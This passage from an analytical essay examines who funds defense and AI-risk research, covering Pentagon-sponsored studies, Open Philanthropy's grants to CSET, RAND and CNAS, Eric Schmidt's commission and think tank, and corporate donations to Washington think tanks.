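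One NDRI study shows how critical a center can be of the department that pays it. In 2019 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), a new office meant to spread AI through the armed forces, paid for an independent assessment of the department's position in AI. Danielle Tarraf and colleagues published it that year as *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*. The study went through the same system as scenario studies do, though it examined the present rather than possible futures.

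The study examined the state of AI in areas relevant to defense, how well placed the Defense Department was to use it, and which changes inside and outside the department would help. Tarraf and colleagues found that the department had an ambitious vision for AI but lacked the baselines and metrics to measure progress toward it. They also found serious problems with its data and with how it developed and kept AI talent. They concluded that methods for testing AI were nowhere close to ensuring that it would perform safely, especially in systems whose failure could kill people.

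They also concluded that the department had not given the JAIC the authority, resources or information about other offices' work that it needed. They were criticizing the Pentagon, but the JAIC's leaders could also use the finding to ask for more power. Congress strengthened the office in the defense act for 2021, moving it directly under the deputy secretary and letting it buy some technology itself.

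The study is therefore good evidence that NDRI could embarrass the department as a whole, but weaker evidence that it could disappoint the office that funded the work. NDRI did advise the JAIC to write a five-year plan with ways to measure results, but a recommendation to abolish the JAIC would have been stronger evidence of its independence. Nothing public suggests that the JAIC altered the findings, and the researchers may have been right that the office could not coordinate much without authority.

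### The JASON report and artificial general intelligence

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly academics, who have advised the government on technical questions since 1960. It is not an FFRDC, but MITRE managed its contract when the Pentagon's assistant secretary for research and engineering commissioned a study of AI. JASON delivered *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD* in January 2017.

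The sponsor asked about unclassified basic research that might be useful to the Pentagon. Most of the people who briefed the group were academics. The sponsor did not ask for a scenario in which an AI system escaped control, or for an estimate of how likely that was. The request suited an office that had to decide which science to support, but it gave the panel little reason to look closely at long-range dangers.

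JASON defined AI as the ability of computers to do particular tasks that people do with their brains. It described AGI as a humanlike ability to pursue long-term goals and act with purpose, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group. JASON saw rapid progress in AI but no comparable progress in AGI. It wrote that the Pentagon's partly autonomous weapons were "not even a small step" toward machines that set their own goals. It also reported that most computer scientists regarded claims of an existential threat from AI as uninformed at best.

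JASON's view of AGI is now out of date. Its report treated AGI as a small research area separate from the neural networks that were producing practical successes. Engineers then scaled up neural networks into general-purpose models that write software, answer questions in most academic fields and carry out long tasks with little supervision. People still dispute whether these models count as AGI and whether they could threaten humanity, but JASON's account no longer reflects expert opinion. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern neural networks, signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. With its 2025 exercise on uncontrolled AI agents, RAND took seriously a danger that JASON had dismissed eight years earlier.

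The panel's analysis of engineering was much better. It warned that deep neural networks were so intricate that people had little intuition for how they would fail. It doubted that the usual software checks would work on them, and called this a potential roadblock to military use, especially in lethal systems. Tarraf and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about testing two years later.

The narrow question and the choice of briefers are more likely than the Pentagon's money to explain why JASON dismissed existential risk. A military that wants more autonomous systems has little reason to welcome alarm about them, but many academic computer scientists also dismissed the risk in 2016, and JASON drew on them. The panel was also willing to criticize its sponsor's vocabulary, warning that the term "autonomous weapons" could confuse the public. A sponsor who had asked what would happen if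 AGI arrived by 2035 would have forced the panel to think about a future it considered remote.

### Security and dependence

Long-term agreements give analysts some protection. A center does not have to win an open competition for every study, so it can keep specialists between projects and build knowledge that a new contractor would lack. A center with many work sponsors can also keep operating if it angers one office. GAO found that the five study centers started about 600 projects a year between fiscal 2013 and 2017, costing from about $2,000 to $11 million each. In one study that GAO examined, a center traced cost overruns in weapons programs partly to the department's own assumptions, and officials said the work helped change policy and training.

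But about 93 percent of those projects began at the Pentagon's request. A center that wants to study a danger the department has ignored must find a willing office or use its limited money for independent research. RAND says its national security division's agenda is aligned with the department's "evolving priorities," which include homeland defense, war with a great power and the security effects of emerging technology. Many AI studies would fit those priorities, but a study of how the department's rush to adopt AI might cause an accident would need a sponsor more willing to take risks.

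Other critics object to the lack of competition. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) cites a 1997 Defense Science Board report that called the lack of competition unjustified for much of the centers' work. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders, argued that companies could now provide most of the technical services once available only from these centers. It accepted that access to confidential data and freedom from conflicts of interest were sometimes good reasons to use the centers. More competition might produce cheaper studies, but it would also bring in companies that hope to sell AI systems to the Defense Department and make analysts more anxious about the next contract.

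JASON's reliance on one customer put it at risk in 2019, when the Pentagon declined to renew the contract that supported the group. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons stepped in to keep JASON going.

IDA had a worse setback in 2025, when it lost its work providing technical expertise to the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks how weapons perform in realistic conditions. That May, Hegseth cut the office from 118 civilian employees to 30, plus 15 uniformed staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He called much of its work redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office then terminated all of IDA's tasks for it, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. IDA's leaders had considered such an outcome unlikely.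 Its president told staff that the loss affected the whole institute, which could not sustain its current staffing.

IDA's sponsoring agreement with the acquisition and sustainment office preserved its status as a federally funded center but did not guarantee funding from any particular customer. No public evidence shows that Hegseth was punishing IDA for a finding. But analysts at every center could see that a single notice could end several years of work for one office, and some may start to censor themselves.

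Other recent changes have been milder. The ceiling on staff years at study centers rose slightly, from 1,125 in 2018 to 1,148 in the Pentagon's more recent figures. The government's 2025 rewrite of its purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, put the provisions on these centers in a new subpart (*FAR Part 35*, 2025). It kept the duties of objectivity, independence and disclosure, as well as the review before renewal.

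In 2026 the Pentagon finished a review of its military laboratories that also evaluated the federally funded research centers. Joseph Jewell, the assistant secretary who led it, called the research infrastructure "fundamentally sound," ExecutiveGov reported. He told DefenseScoop that the department wanted its research organizations to work together better and faster under a single technology chief, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Under the Pentagon's rules, the under secretary approves every center's sponsoring agreement and decides whether the center continues. GAO found that the under secretary's office received the centers' five-year reviews but had no guarantee of getting the annual data on their performance.

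## Philanthropies concerned with AI risk

Government clients commission most of the work at the federally funded centers, so the centers may not study a danger that no client asks about, such as an AI system escaping human control. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began paying security experts to think about how people could lose control of technology. Most of its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

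### From one report to a new think tank

In August 2017 Open Philanthropy gave a grant to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that allowed Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, to write *Technology Roulette*. The report covered how the national security community could manage the risk of losing control of advanced technology. In September 2018 Open Philanthropy added $400,352 so that Danzig could present these ideas to American officials and security leaders abroad, according to its *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*.

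Danzig thought that security officials confused technological superiority with security. A country with the best weapons can still have accidents or suffer from "emergent effects," which appear in a whole system although no single part has them. His example was the First World War.

Four months after the second grant, Open Philanthropy used this argument to justify a far larger grant of $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy was unusually frank about its reasoning on the grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected fast progress in AI to bring more frequent demands for government action, with results that would depend on details nobody could foresee in 2019, so it wanted well-informed advisers in place early. It also believed that some of the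 most important dangers were accidents, arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, and that single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse.

A footnote on the same page discloses that Open Philanthropy had funded outreach about *Technology Roulette*, but omits the earlier grant for the report itself. The omission was probably careless, since Open Philanthropy described that grant elsewhere on its website. But someone who read only the CSET page could think Open Philanthropy had found outside support for its view, when it had paid for the report it was citing.

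Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021. That August it added $38.9 million over three years. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists the August grant as general support meant especially for work on security and AI. Together with an earlier grant, these come to about $102 million.

Its grants to CNAS grew more slowly. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes a grant of $101,187 over 18 months for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts. The group was to look for ways to keep military AI from causing miscalculation and conflict between states. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists a July 2022 grant of $5.1 million over three years for AI policy and governance. Good Ventures also lists a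 later grant of $8.3 million over another three years.

Open Philanthropy recommended a smaller grant of $365,361 specifically for Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation to study hypothetical scenarios about AI and strategic stability, according to a copy of the database entry in Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI and Strategic Stability*. The amount is close to the cost of the invented $400,000 study of an escaped AI. The grant set the subject, although the researchers may have proposed it.

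### Jason Matheny

Open Philanthropy cared a great deal about who would run CSET. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, has a doctorate in applied economics and worked at Oxford University, the World Bank and Princeton University before he joined the government, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*. He rose to director of IARPA, the intelligence research agency that had run the forecasting tournament, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. After CSET, he led White House policy on technology and national security, and in July 2022 he became president of RAND, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) published by Congress.

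In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways to do good. It thought he combined these qualities with government experience to a unique degree, and it had checked his reputation in confidential conversations with defense, intelligence and policy leaders. It warned that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if he left.

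Matheny did leave, and Open Philanthropy kept funding CSET. Dewey Murdick had replaced him by the time CSET announced that a bigger grant from its main funder would take its total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. So the warning was not a strict condition, though the change from Matheny to Murdick was a fairly weak test of it, because Murdick belonged to the founding team that Open Philanthropy had praised in 2019. Another member of that team, Helen Toner, had come to CSET from a research job at Open Philanthropy.

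### Six gifts to RAND

Open Philanthropy made its first gift to RAND for AI-related work nine months after Matheny took over. Five more followed over the next two years.

| Date | Amount | How Matheny allocated the money |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training program and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The training program, RAND's graduate school, a new China research center and a research fund |
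| April 2024 | $2.5 million | The training program and the research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

The gifts total $32 million. Open Philanthropy lists the first on a grant page and the second in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* gives the month of the third. The July date for the $5 million gift is an inference, because Open Philanthropy's summary gives only the year. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, which covers the August gift, mentions support the month before, and no other listed gift fits. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*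 lists the last gift.

The main term of all six gifts was that RAND would spend the money at Matheny's discretion. The public summaries mention no promised report and no right for the funder to see drafts, though the gift letters may include other terms. As described, this is among the loosest arrangements a sponsor can make with an outside organization.

It is harder to tell how free Matheny was in practice. Each summary describes the gift and his allocation of it together, so readers can't know whether he had discussed his plans with Open Philanthropy before it gave. Open Philanthropy filed all six gifts under "potential risks from advanced AI," and its AI governance staff recommended them, so any president hoping for another gift would have known what the earlier ones were for. But Matheny put some of the money into a graduate school and a center on China, and the funder gave again afterward.

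Open Philanthropy explained its decision by saying that it trusted him and had been impressed by his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. It had funded most of his work at CSET, so it was partly judging the results of its own earlier grant.

In addition to these six gifts, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $14 million on the recommendation of its biosecurity program, for a total of $46 million. Matheny also had discretion over this money, and he assigned it to research on biosecurity and pandemics and to training people for the field. Open Philanthropy does not count the $14 million as AI funding.

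### How much of RAND's income this is

RAND's audited accounts put the gifts in proportion. Its fiscal year ends in September.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $32.7 million | $96.7 million |
| Total revenue, including investment gains | $510.7 million | $555.7 million |
| Contributions as a share of total revenue | 6% | 17% |
| Federal agencies' share of US contract and grant revenue | 89% | 92% |
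| Year-end balance restricted by donors to Global and Emerging Risks, the division that studies AGI | $8.6 million | $18.6 million |

Four of the six gifts, worth $24 million in total, came in fiscal 2024. If RAND recorded them all as contributions when it received them, they made up almost three-quarters of that year's contributions but less than 5 percent of its total revenue. RAND may have recorded some as grants, which it counts separately.

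Only one of Open Philanthropy's listed AI gifts, for $2.5 million, fell in fiscal 2025, so these gifts can't account for the $64 million rise in contributions to RAND that year. Part of the rise may have come from the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by TED. It raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort by RAND and the nonprofit METR to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR's work, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), which appeared nine days into RAND's fiscal 2025. Even if RAND received the other $21 million and booked all of it that year, two-thirds of the increase would remain unexplained.

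The increase was not all for AI, and its size also depends on when donors make their pledges. RAND records an unconditional pledge as revenue when the donor makes it, so a pledge of $30 million over three years adds nearly all of that sum to the first year's total. RAND had $49.5 million in unpaid pledges in September 2025, up from $26.3 million a year earlier. The accounts do not name the donor behind most of these pledges. The tax return for the year, RAND (2026), came out in July, but American law lets charities like RAND leave donors' names out of the public copy.

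In fiscal 2024, RAND recorded only $3.8 million in contributions without donor restrictions, far less than the $24 million that Open Philanthropy gave for Matheny to spend at his discretion. RAND may have treated a gift for "emerging technology" as restricted to that broad purpose or to a period of time, or it may have recorded some of the money as grants. In fiscal 2025, its managers found that they had wrongly labeled some earlier contributions as restricted to a purpose, which was one reason they moved $9.3 million out of the restricted category.

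The federal government remains by far RAND's largest source of income. It accounts for 92 percent of RAND's income from US contracts and grants, so it paid at most about $392 million of the $426 million that RAND earned from contracts and grants worldwide. That upper limit is about four times what all donors contributed. If RAND as a whole depends too heavily on any funder to risk offending it, that funder is the federal government, but a single research center inside RAND can be in a very different position.

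### Who pays for the AGI center

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI studies how artificial general intelligence could affect national security and world politics, and it has run hundreds of "Day After" exercises about crises caused by advanced AI. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the center pays for its research with gifts from philanthropic supporters and income from operations, but RAND does not give the proportions. RAND's operating income comes largely from contracts and grants, so some of the center's money may have come originally from government clients who had no say in how the center used it.

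RAND lists 19 donors that support its Global and Emerging Risks division as a whole, including Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures and the Audacious Project. The list also includes Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and has long funded work on AI risk; Longview, which advises wealthy donors; and Founders Pledge, whose members promise to give away part of what they make from selling their companies. Other donors, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, have much broader interests.

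The list gives no amounts, dates or projects, and the division also houses centers on China and American grand strategy as well as a forecasting initiative. The list therefore doesn't show whether Tallinn paid for an AGI exercise, a forecasting project or something else. It also contains fewer independent sources than names, since Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have separate entries although most of the money behind them is the same.

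Donors can matter a great deal to RAND's standing center on AGI even if, as RAND says, the center starts its own projects and donors do not influence its findings. Few government clients had asked for such a center, and gifts helped make it possible. The gifts could therefore lead policymakers to hear more about AGI even if donors never suggested an exercise.

### The case for discretionary money

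Supporters of discretionary gifts see the freedom to change topics as the gifts' main advantage. A contractor who has promised a client a report on one topic has to deliver it, even if a more important topic comes up halfway through. Murdick made this argument when CSET announced its bigger grant, saying that the funding let researchers pursue the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables" and that experts set the research agenda.

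CSET's favorite example is its paper on the importance of AI chips, which its annual report says came out a year before the pandemic's semiconductor shortages became front-page news (CSET, 2026). But CSET chose this example itself, and any think tank can find one well-timed paper in seven years of work. The CNAS working group on military AI is a better example. A Pentagon office would have had difficulty paying Russian and Chinese experts to help work out how to avoid an accidental war, but a philanthropy could do it for about $100,000.

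There is also some evidence that CSET did not simply repeat its founder's opinions. Open Philanthropy created it partly because it thought security officials were too focused on superiority. In 2025 CSET held a symposium called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition," and it promised to put more work into comparing the American and Chinese technology sectors in 2026. But the symposium's title is weak evidence of what the speakers argued, and Open Philanthropy was not among CSET's donors in 2025. The symposium may reflect CSET's independence, its new donors or the mood in Washington.

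### The case that choosing is influence enough

Even if Open Philanthropy never edited a CSET draft, critics can argue that it had little need to, because it had already chosen to back a respected university, a director whose concerns it shared, and a first subject, AI, that was its own priority.

The 2019 grant page supports this argument on one policy question. Open Philanthropy worried that a new center could draw attention to AI and lead to premature regulation. It funded CSET partly because it believed the center shared its "interest in caution on this front." If CSET later advised caution about regulation, that would be a selection effect, because the funder had looked for agreement on this question before making the grant. The advice would not be evidence that anyone had changed CSET's mind, or that an independent body had examined the question and happened to agree with the funder.

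The problem grows when one funder supports several institutions. Open Philanthropy gave CSET about $102 million, RAND $32 million for AI-related work and CNAS more than $13 million in its two largest grants. The same program officer, Luke Muehlhauser, investigated the founding grant to CSET and recommended at least four of the six gifts to RAND. An official who hears similar warnings about AI from all three institutions may treat them as more independent than they are. Their agreement is still some evidence, because each has its own staff, reviewers and other funders, but it is weaker evidence than if they had found their money separately.

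Most of this applies to government sponsors too. The Office of Net Assessment also chose its researchers and subjects, and it classified the list. Open Philanthropy published its grants with amounts and often with reasons, so outsiders can criticize them in detail. The government's choices are subject to elections and to congressional oversight, which has sometimes been weak, but nobody outside Open Philanthropy could overrule Muehlhauser and his colleagues.

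Regardless of anyone's motives, I think discretionary gifts gave researchers real freedom within a field that the funder had chosen.

### The claim of political caution

A critic in the AI safety community has argued that Open Philanthropy avoids policy work that looks even slightly right of center because Moskovitz, who is active in Democratic politics, does not want to be associated with it. If so, grantees would have reason to censor themselves by keeping their distance from Republicans, even if no one told them to. The critic also thinks the funder prefers groups that look professional, avoid public statements and follow its requests about messaging.

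The reply to the critic was that Open Philanthropy funds openly nonpartisan work, such as the Horizon fellowship, which places fellows in the offices of both parties. The critic accepted this and added that many of the funder's staff would like to support more organizations on the right. But the critic predicted that a grantee would risk its funding by becoming closely associated with Republicans, though not with Democrats.

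This is a plausible account of how a donor could influence people without giving an order, but the evidence for it is weak. The critic pieced it together from things heard privately and did not name a grantee that had lost funding this way. A good test would be a group that shifted to the right while it depended on this funder. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, gave the main speech at CSET's conference in October 2025, which might suggest such a shift. But Open Philanthropy was not among CSET's donors that year, so the case can't show whether the account is right.

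### Changes in 2026

Coefficient Giving has also used a request for proposals on AI governance, which gives it more say over topics than a discretionary gift does. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Request for Proposals* gives a closing date of January 25, 2026. According to Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, the request covers six subject areas, including technical AI governance, government regulation and the safety policies of leading AI companies. Applicants design their own projects but know from the start which subjects the funder wants, so a researcher who thinks that catastrophic risk gets too much attention has little reason to apply.

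In February 2026, *The Geopolitics of AGI* (Mitre and Predd 2026) described RAND's work on AGI as an initiative. RAND has since made it a center, with Joel Predd as director. Centers are usually harder to close than initiatives, so this one will probably need steady gifts or a larger share of RAND's own income.

By contrast, CSET's *Funding Policy* does not list Open Philanthropy, under either of its names, among donors in 2025, although it is the only donor in the top category, $10 million or more, on the cumulative list. Its absence may not reflect a disagreement, because the large grants were due to run out by around that time and the 2025 list includes only those who gave that year. Toner, the former Open Philanthropy analyst, became interim executive director in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*.

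The largest gifts to CSET in 2025, of at least $1 million each, came from private donor Craig Falls and from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. CSET says it takes money only from those who respect its intellectual independence. It now has to maintain that independence from Google while studying the company's AI products and Chinese rivals.

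## Technology fortunes, AI companies and arms makers

Google's gift to CSET is stakeholder funding, which is money from a party that stands to gain or lose from the policies analysts examine. Amazon, Nvidia and Lockheed Martin also give to think tanks that write about AI and future wars, and all three sell things those think tanks might advise the government to buy. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has had more roles in this field than any company. He has chaired a government commission on AI, founded and funded his own think tank, given to others, and invested in AI and defense firms.

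### Eric Schmidt's commission and his think tank

Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) from its early days until it closed in 2021. Congress, rather than Schmidt, funded it. In *The Final Report*, the commissioners concluded that the government was not prepared to defend the United States in the coming AI era. They wanted the Pentagon to lay the foundations for widespread use of AI by 2025. They also called for substantial new public investment in AI research and for a national research infrastructure that would give more people access to computing. They warned that the country was losing its edge in chips and said it should stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries.

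Congress wrote more than 100 of the report's recommendations into law in 2021, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute.

Schmidt's fellow commissioners included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In 2022 the Pentagon gave those four companies a shared cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. This looks like a conflict of interest, although in 2018, well before the commission's final report, the Pentagon had announced that it planned to buy commercial cloud services. The commissioners also recommended measures that could slow sales, such as better testing of military AI and steps to reduce the strategic risks of autonomous weapons.

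In October 2021 Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to make recommendations on long-term American competitiveness. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) names Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, and Michèle Flournoy, a former chief executive of CNAS, as board members. SCSP also hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff. This time Schmidt paid for the work, through a fund that he controls with his wife, Wendy, and SCSP operated as a program of that fund. He therefore had about as much formal power over SCSP's work as a defense secretary has over the Office of Net Assessment.

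SCSP kept the commission's focus on China. Schmidt, testifying for SCSP in May 2023, told a House committee that AI was at the center of US-China competition and that the future of free societies was at stake. The privacy group EPIC points to an SCSP blog post that dismissed protective AI regulation as "FOMO" and "virtue signaling."

### The conflict-of-interest criticism

Critics say Schmidt was advising the government on a market he had money in. At least 57 AI companies received investment from venture funds that he ran or had a stake in, according to PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* argues that he and his associates helped shape the law that subsidized American chipmaking, and that his investments could benefit from it. After SCSP's first report, in September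 2022, the government ethics scholar John Pelissero commented on Schmidt's apparent conflicts of interest, according to Santa Clara University's *Ex-Google CEO Criticized After Release of China Report*.

In 2019, while Schmidt was warning that Beijing would use AI to advance an autocratic agenda, his foundation, which later housed SCSP, put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings. Tech Transparency Project found the investment in tax filings and reported it in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*. It also obtained emails in which an employee of Schmidt's private venture asked the commission's staff to suggest people he could meet in a personal capacity on a trip to China. A research director replied that they would be happy to help, although ethics rules bar officials in Schmidt's position from using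 government staff time for personal purposes.

SCSP declined to comment on these findings, and Schmidt's private venture, Schmidt Futures, did not respond. In his *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (2023), a form filed before his House testimony, Schmidt wrote that neither he nor SCSP had received federal money related to the hearing in the previous three years. He named four companies in which he was a director, officer or adviser, including Rebellion Defense, which sells software to the military. He also mentioned "numerous investments" but didn't list them, and the form didn't ask him to. He had earlier given the commission a 38-page financial disclosure, far longer than those of his fellow commissioners. EPIC requested it under the freedom of information law, but the government withheld all of it.

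The Hillhouse investment is embarrassing, but it doesn't fit the claim that Schmidt shaped his advice to suit his portfolio. If Washington had responded to his warnings by cutting Chinese AI companies off from American technology, that holding would probably have lost value, though his American holdings might have gained. He had stakes in dozens of companies in both countries, so almost any AI policy would benefit some of his investments. To judge which policies would have benefited him overall, the public would need to know the size of each stake, and the withheld disclosure might have helped with that.

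There is also a practical case for appointing people like Schmidt, since a commission on AI with no members who had built or financed the technology would have known much less about it. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called Schmidt a "helpful resource." But the commission could have used his expertise without having him as chair, and without the government keeping his finances secret.

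Schmidt also gives to think tanks he does not run. He gave CNAS between $250,000 and $499,999 in the year to September 2024, and his philanthropy Schmidt Sciences appears on CSET's cumulative donor list at between $15,000 and $199,999. By 2025 he was chair and chief executive of the rocket company Relativity Space, according to GMF, a think tank that hosted him for a talk on the future of defense technology.

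### What the companies give

Many think tanks publish their donors' contributions in ranges. The table shows what ten companies gave to three of the best-known security think tanks in Washington: CNAS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Atlantic Council. The figures come from the CNAS supporters list, CSIS's *Corporations* and the Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026). CSIS's *Our Donors* gives the period the CSIS figures cover.

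| Donor | CNAS, year to September 2024 | CSIS, year to September 2025 | Atlantic Council, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $500,000 or more | $250,000 or more | $100,000–249,999 |
| Amazon Web Services (listed separately) | $100,000–249,999 | Not listed | $500,000–999,999 |
| Microsoft | $500,000 or more | $100,000–249,999 | $100,000–249,999 |
| Google | $250,000–499,999 | $100,000–249,999 | $250,000–499,999 |
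| Meta | $100,000–249,999 | $50,000–99,999 | $100,000–249,999 |
| Nvidia | $100,000–249,999 | $50,000–99,999 | $50,000–99,999 |
| Palantir | $50,000–99,999 | Not listed | $50,000–99,999 |
| Anduril | $50,000–99,999 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Northrop Grumman | $500,000 or more | $250,000 or more | $250,000–499,999 |
| Lockheed Martin | $100,000–249,999 | $250,000 or more | $100,000–249,999 |
| RTX | $100,000–249,999 | $250,000 or more | $100,000–249,999 |

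The low ends of the donation ranges add up to the minimum each group gave. At CNAS, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia together gave at least $1.55 million, while the five biggest traditional defense contractors (Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and Boeing) gave at least $825,000. At the Atlantic Council, the technology companies gave at least $1.1 million and the contractors at least $450,000. At CSIS, the contractors had the higher minimum, $1.1 million compared with $550,000 for the technology companies. The top ranges at CNAS and CSIS have no upper limit, so the group with the lower minimum could have given more in total. Still, a lot of the corporate money in this field comes from technology companies rather than arms makers.

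The Brookings Institution, a larger and broader think tank, reports similar sums. Its *FY25 2nd half Contributor Update* (2026) lists gifts of between $500,000 and $999,999 each from Amazon and Google.org in the second half of 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear on the CNAS, CSIS or Atlantic Council donor lists. The Reagan Foundation lists both companies as members of a defense center at the Reagan Institute but does not give amounts. ITIF, a think tank that studies technology policy, lists Anthropic in *Our Supporters* among donors of more than $10,000. Both companies are also indirectly connected to CSET, which received between $200,000 and $499,999 from the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that they founded with Google and Microsoft. Semafor reported that in August 2026 OpenAI announced $1 million in funding and up to $1 million in credits for 14 outside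 policy projects, but the projects' themes were economic opportunity and resilience rather than war.

Donors get some access in return. CNAS offers its corporate partners private briefings and seminars with national security leaders, and it claims on its fundraising page that they "shape strategic policy conversations." According to the same page, CNAS accepts a contribution only on the written condition that it keeps full control over anything the money pays for. These promises are compatible, since a company can get a chance to make its case without controlling the conclusion. But an analyst who has met Nvidia's executives several times may understand Nvidia's problems better than those of a company that has never donated.

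CNAS's donor list, like RAND's, doesn't show who paid for a particular study. One CNAS report on global computing credits Open Philanthropy for its support and names no chip or cloud company, although several such companies give to CNAS. A reader who checked only the donor list could easily mistake who funded the report.

### The Think Tank Funding Tracker

The best-known attempt to add up such donations comes from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns for military restraint. Its Think Tank Funding Tracker first covered the 50 think tanks it considered the most influential in the United States. According to Quincy's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, researchers collected donation figures from the think tanks' own reports and sorted them by whether the money came from foreign governments, the US government or Pentagon contractors. When a think tank published only a range, they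 counted the low end. To identify contractors, they used the Defense News list of the 100 largest defense companies and added nine more firms, including Palantir, IBM and McKinsey.

| | 2019–2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks covered | 50 | 75 |
| Money from Pentagon contractors | More than $34.7 million | $7 million |
| Largest recipients | Atlantic Council ($10.2 million), CNAS ($6.6 million), CSIS ($4.1 million) | Atlantic Council ($2.53 million), CNAS ($1.42 million), Aspen Institute ($625,000) |
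| Largest donor | Northrop Grumman ($5.6 million) | Northrop Grumman ($1.1 million) |
| Think tanks that disclose no donors | 18 (36%) | 30 (40%) |

The 2024 figures come from *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, a March 2026 Quincy Institute press release, and *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, an article in Quincy's magazine, Responsible Statecraft. The earlier total averages about $6.9 million a year, so contractors' recorded giving barely changed even though the tracker had added 25 think tanks.

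These totals are almost certainly too low. They leave out think tanks that publish nothing about their donors, such as the American Enterprise Institute, where a moderator at a public event once thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support. The 2024 ranking also seems inconsistent with CSIS's own donor list. Five contractors gave CSIS a total of at least $1.25 million in the year to September 2025, twice the amount that placed Aspen third in 2024. Either CSIS received much less from contractors in 2024 or the tracker missed some of their donations.

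The categories matter more for AI because the nine firms that Quincy added do not include Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Nvidia, so the tracker probably leaves out most of the technology money in the table of donors above. It does include MITRE and Mitsubishi, which most people would not think of as weapons makers. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, was the second-largest contractor donor in 2024, and Mitsubishi, a conglomerate, was the third-largest in the earlier period.

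Quincy has a viewpoint too. It openly chose to track categories of donor that it thinks benefit from a militarized foreign policy, and the tracker omits money from foundations, which pay for much of Quincy's own work. Quincy Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports that Quincy received 68 percent of its support from individuals, 32 percent from foundations, and nothing from weapons contractors, foreign governments or the US government. Its website lists the MacArthur Foundation and Stand Together Trust among donors of $500,000 or more, and Open Society Foundations among smaller donors. In May 2025 the Ford Foundation approved $550,000 for Quincy. Ford Foundation's *General support for the expansion of programing* describes the goal as a foreign policy "centered on diplomacy and military restraint." Those donors picked an organization that already agreed with them, as arms makers do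 with many of their gifts.

Quincy states in its original brief that none of the tracker's data implies causation. It was less careful in its 2026 press release, where it suggested that the funding "might explain" why so many think tanks backed the war with Iran. The donations are real, but the tracker can only identify a possible conflict of interest. Quincy has looked for effects of funding in other work, including a study of the debate over Ukraine.

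### What each payer stands to gain

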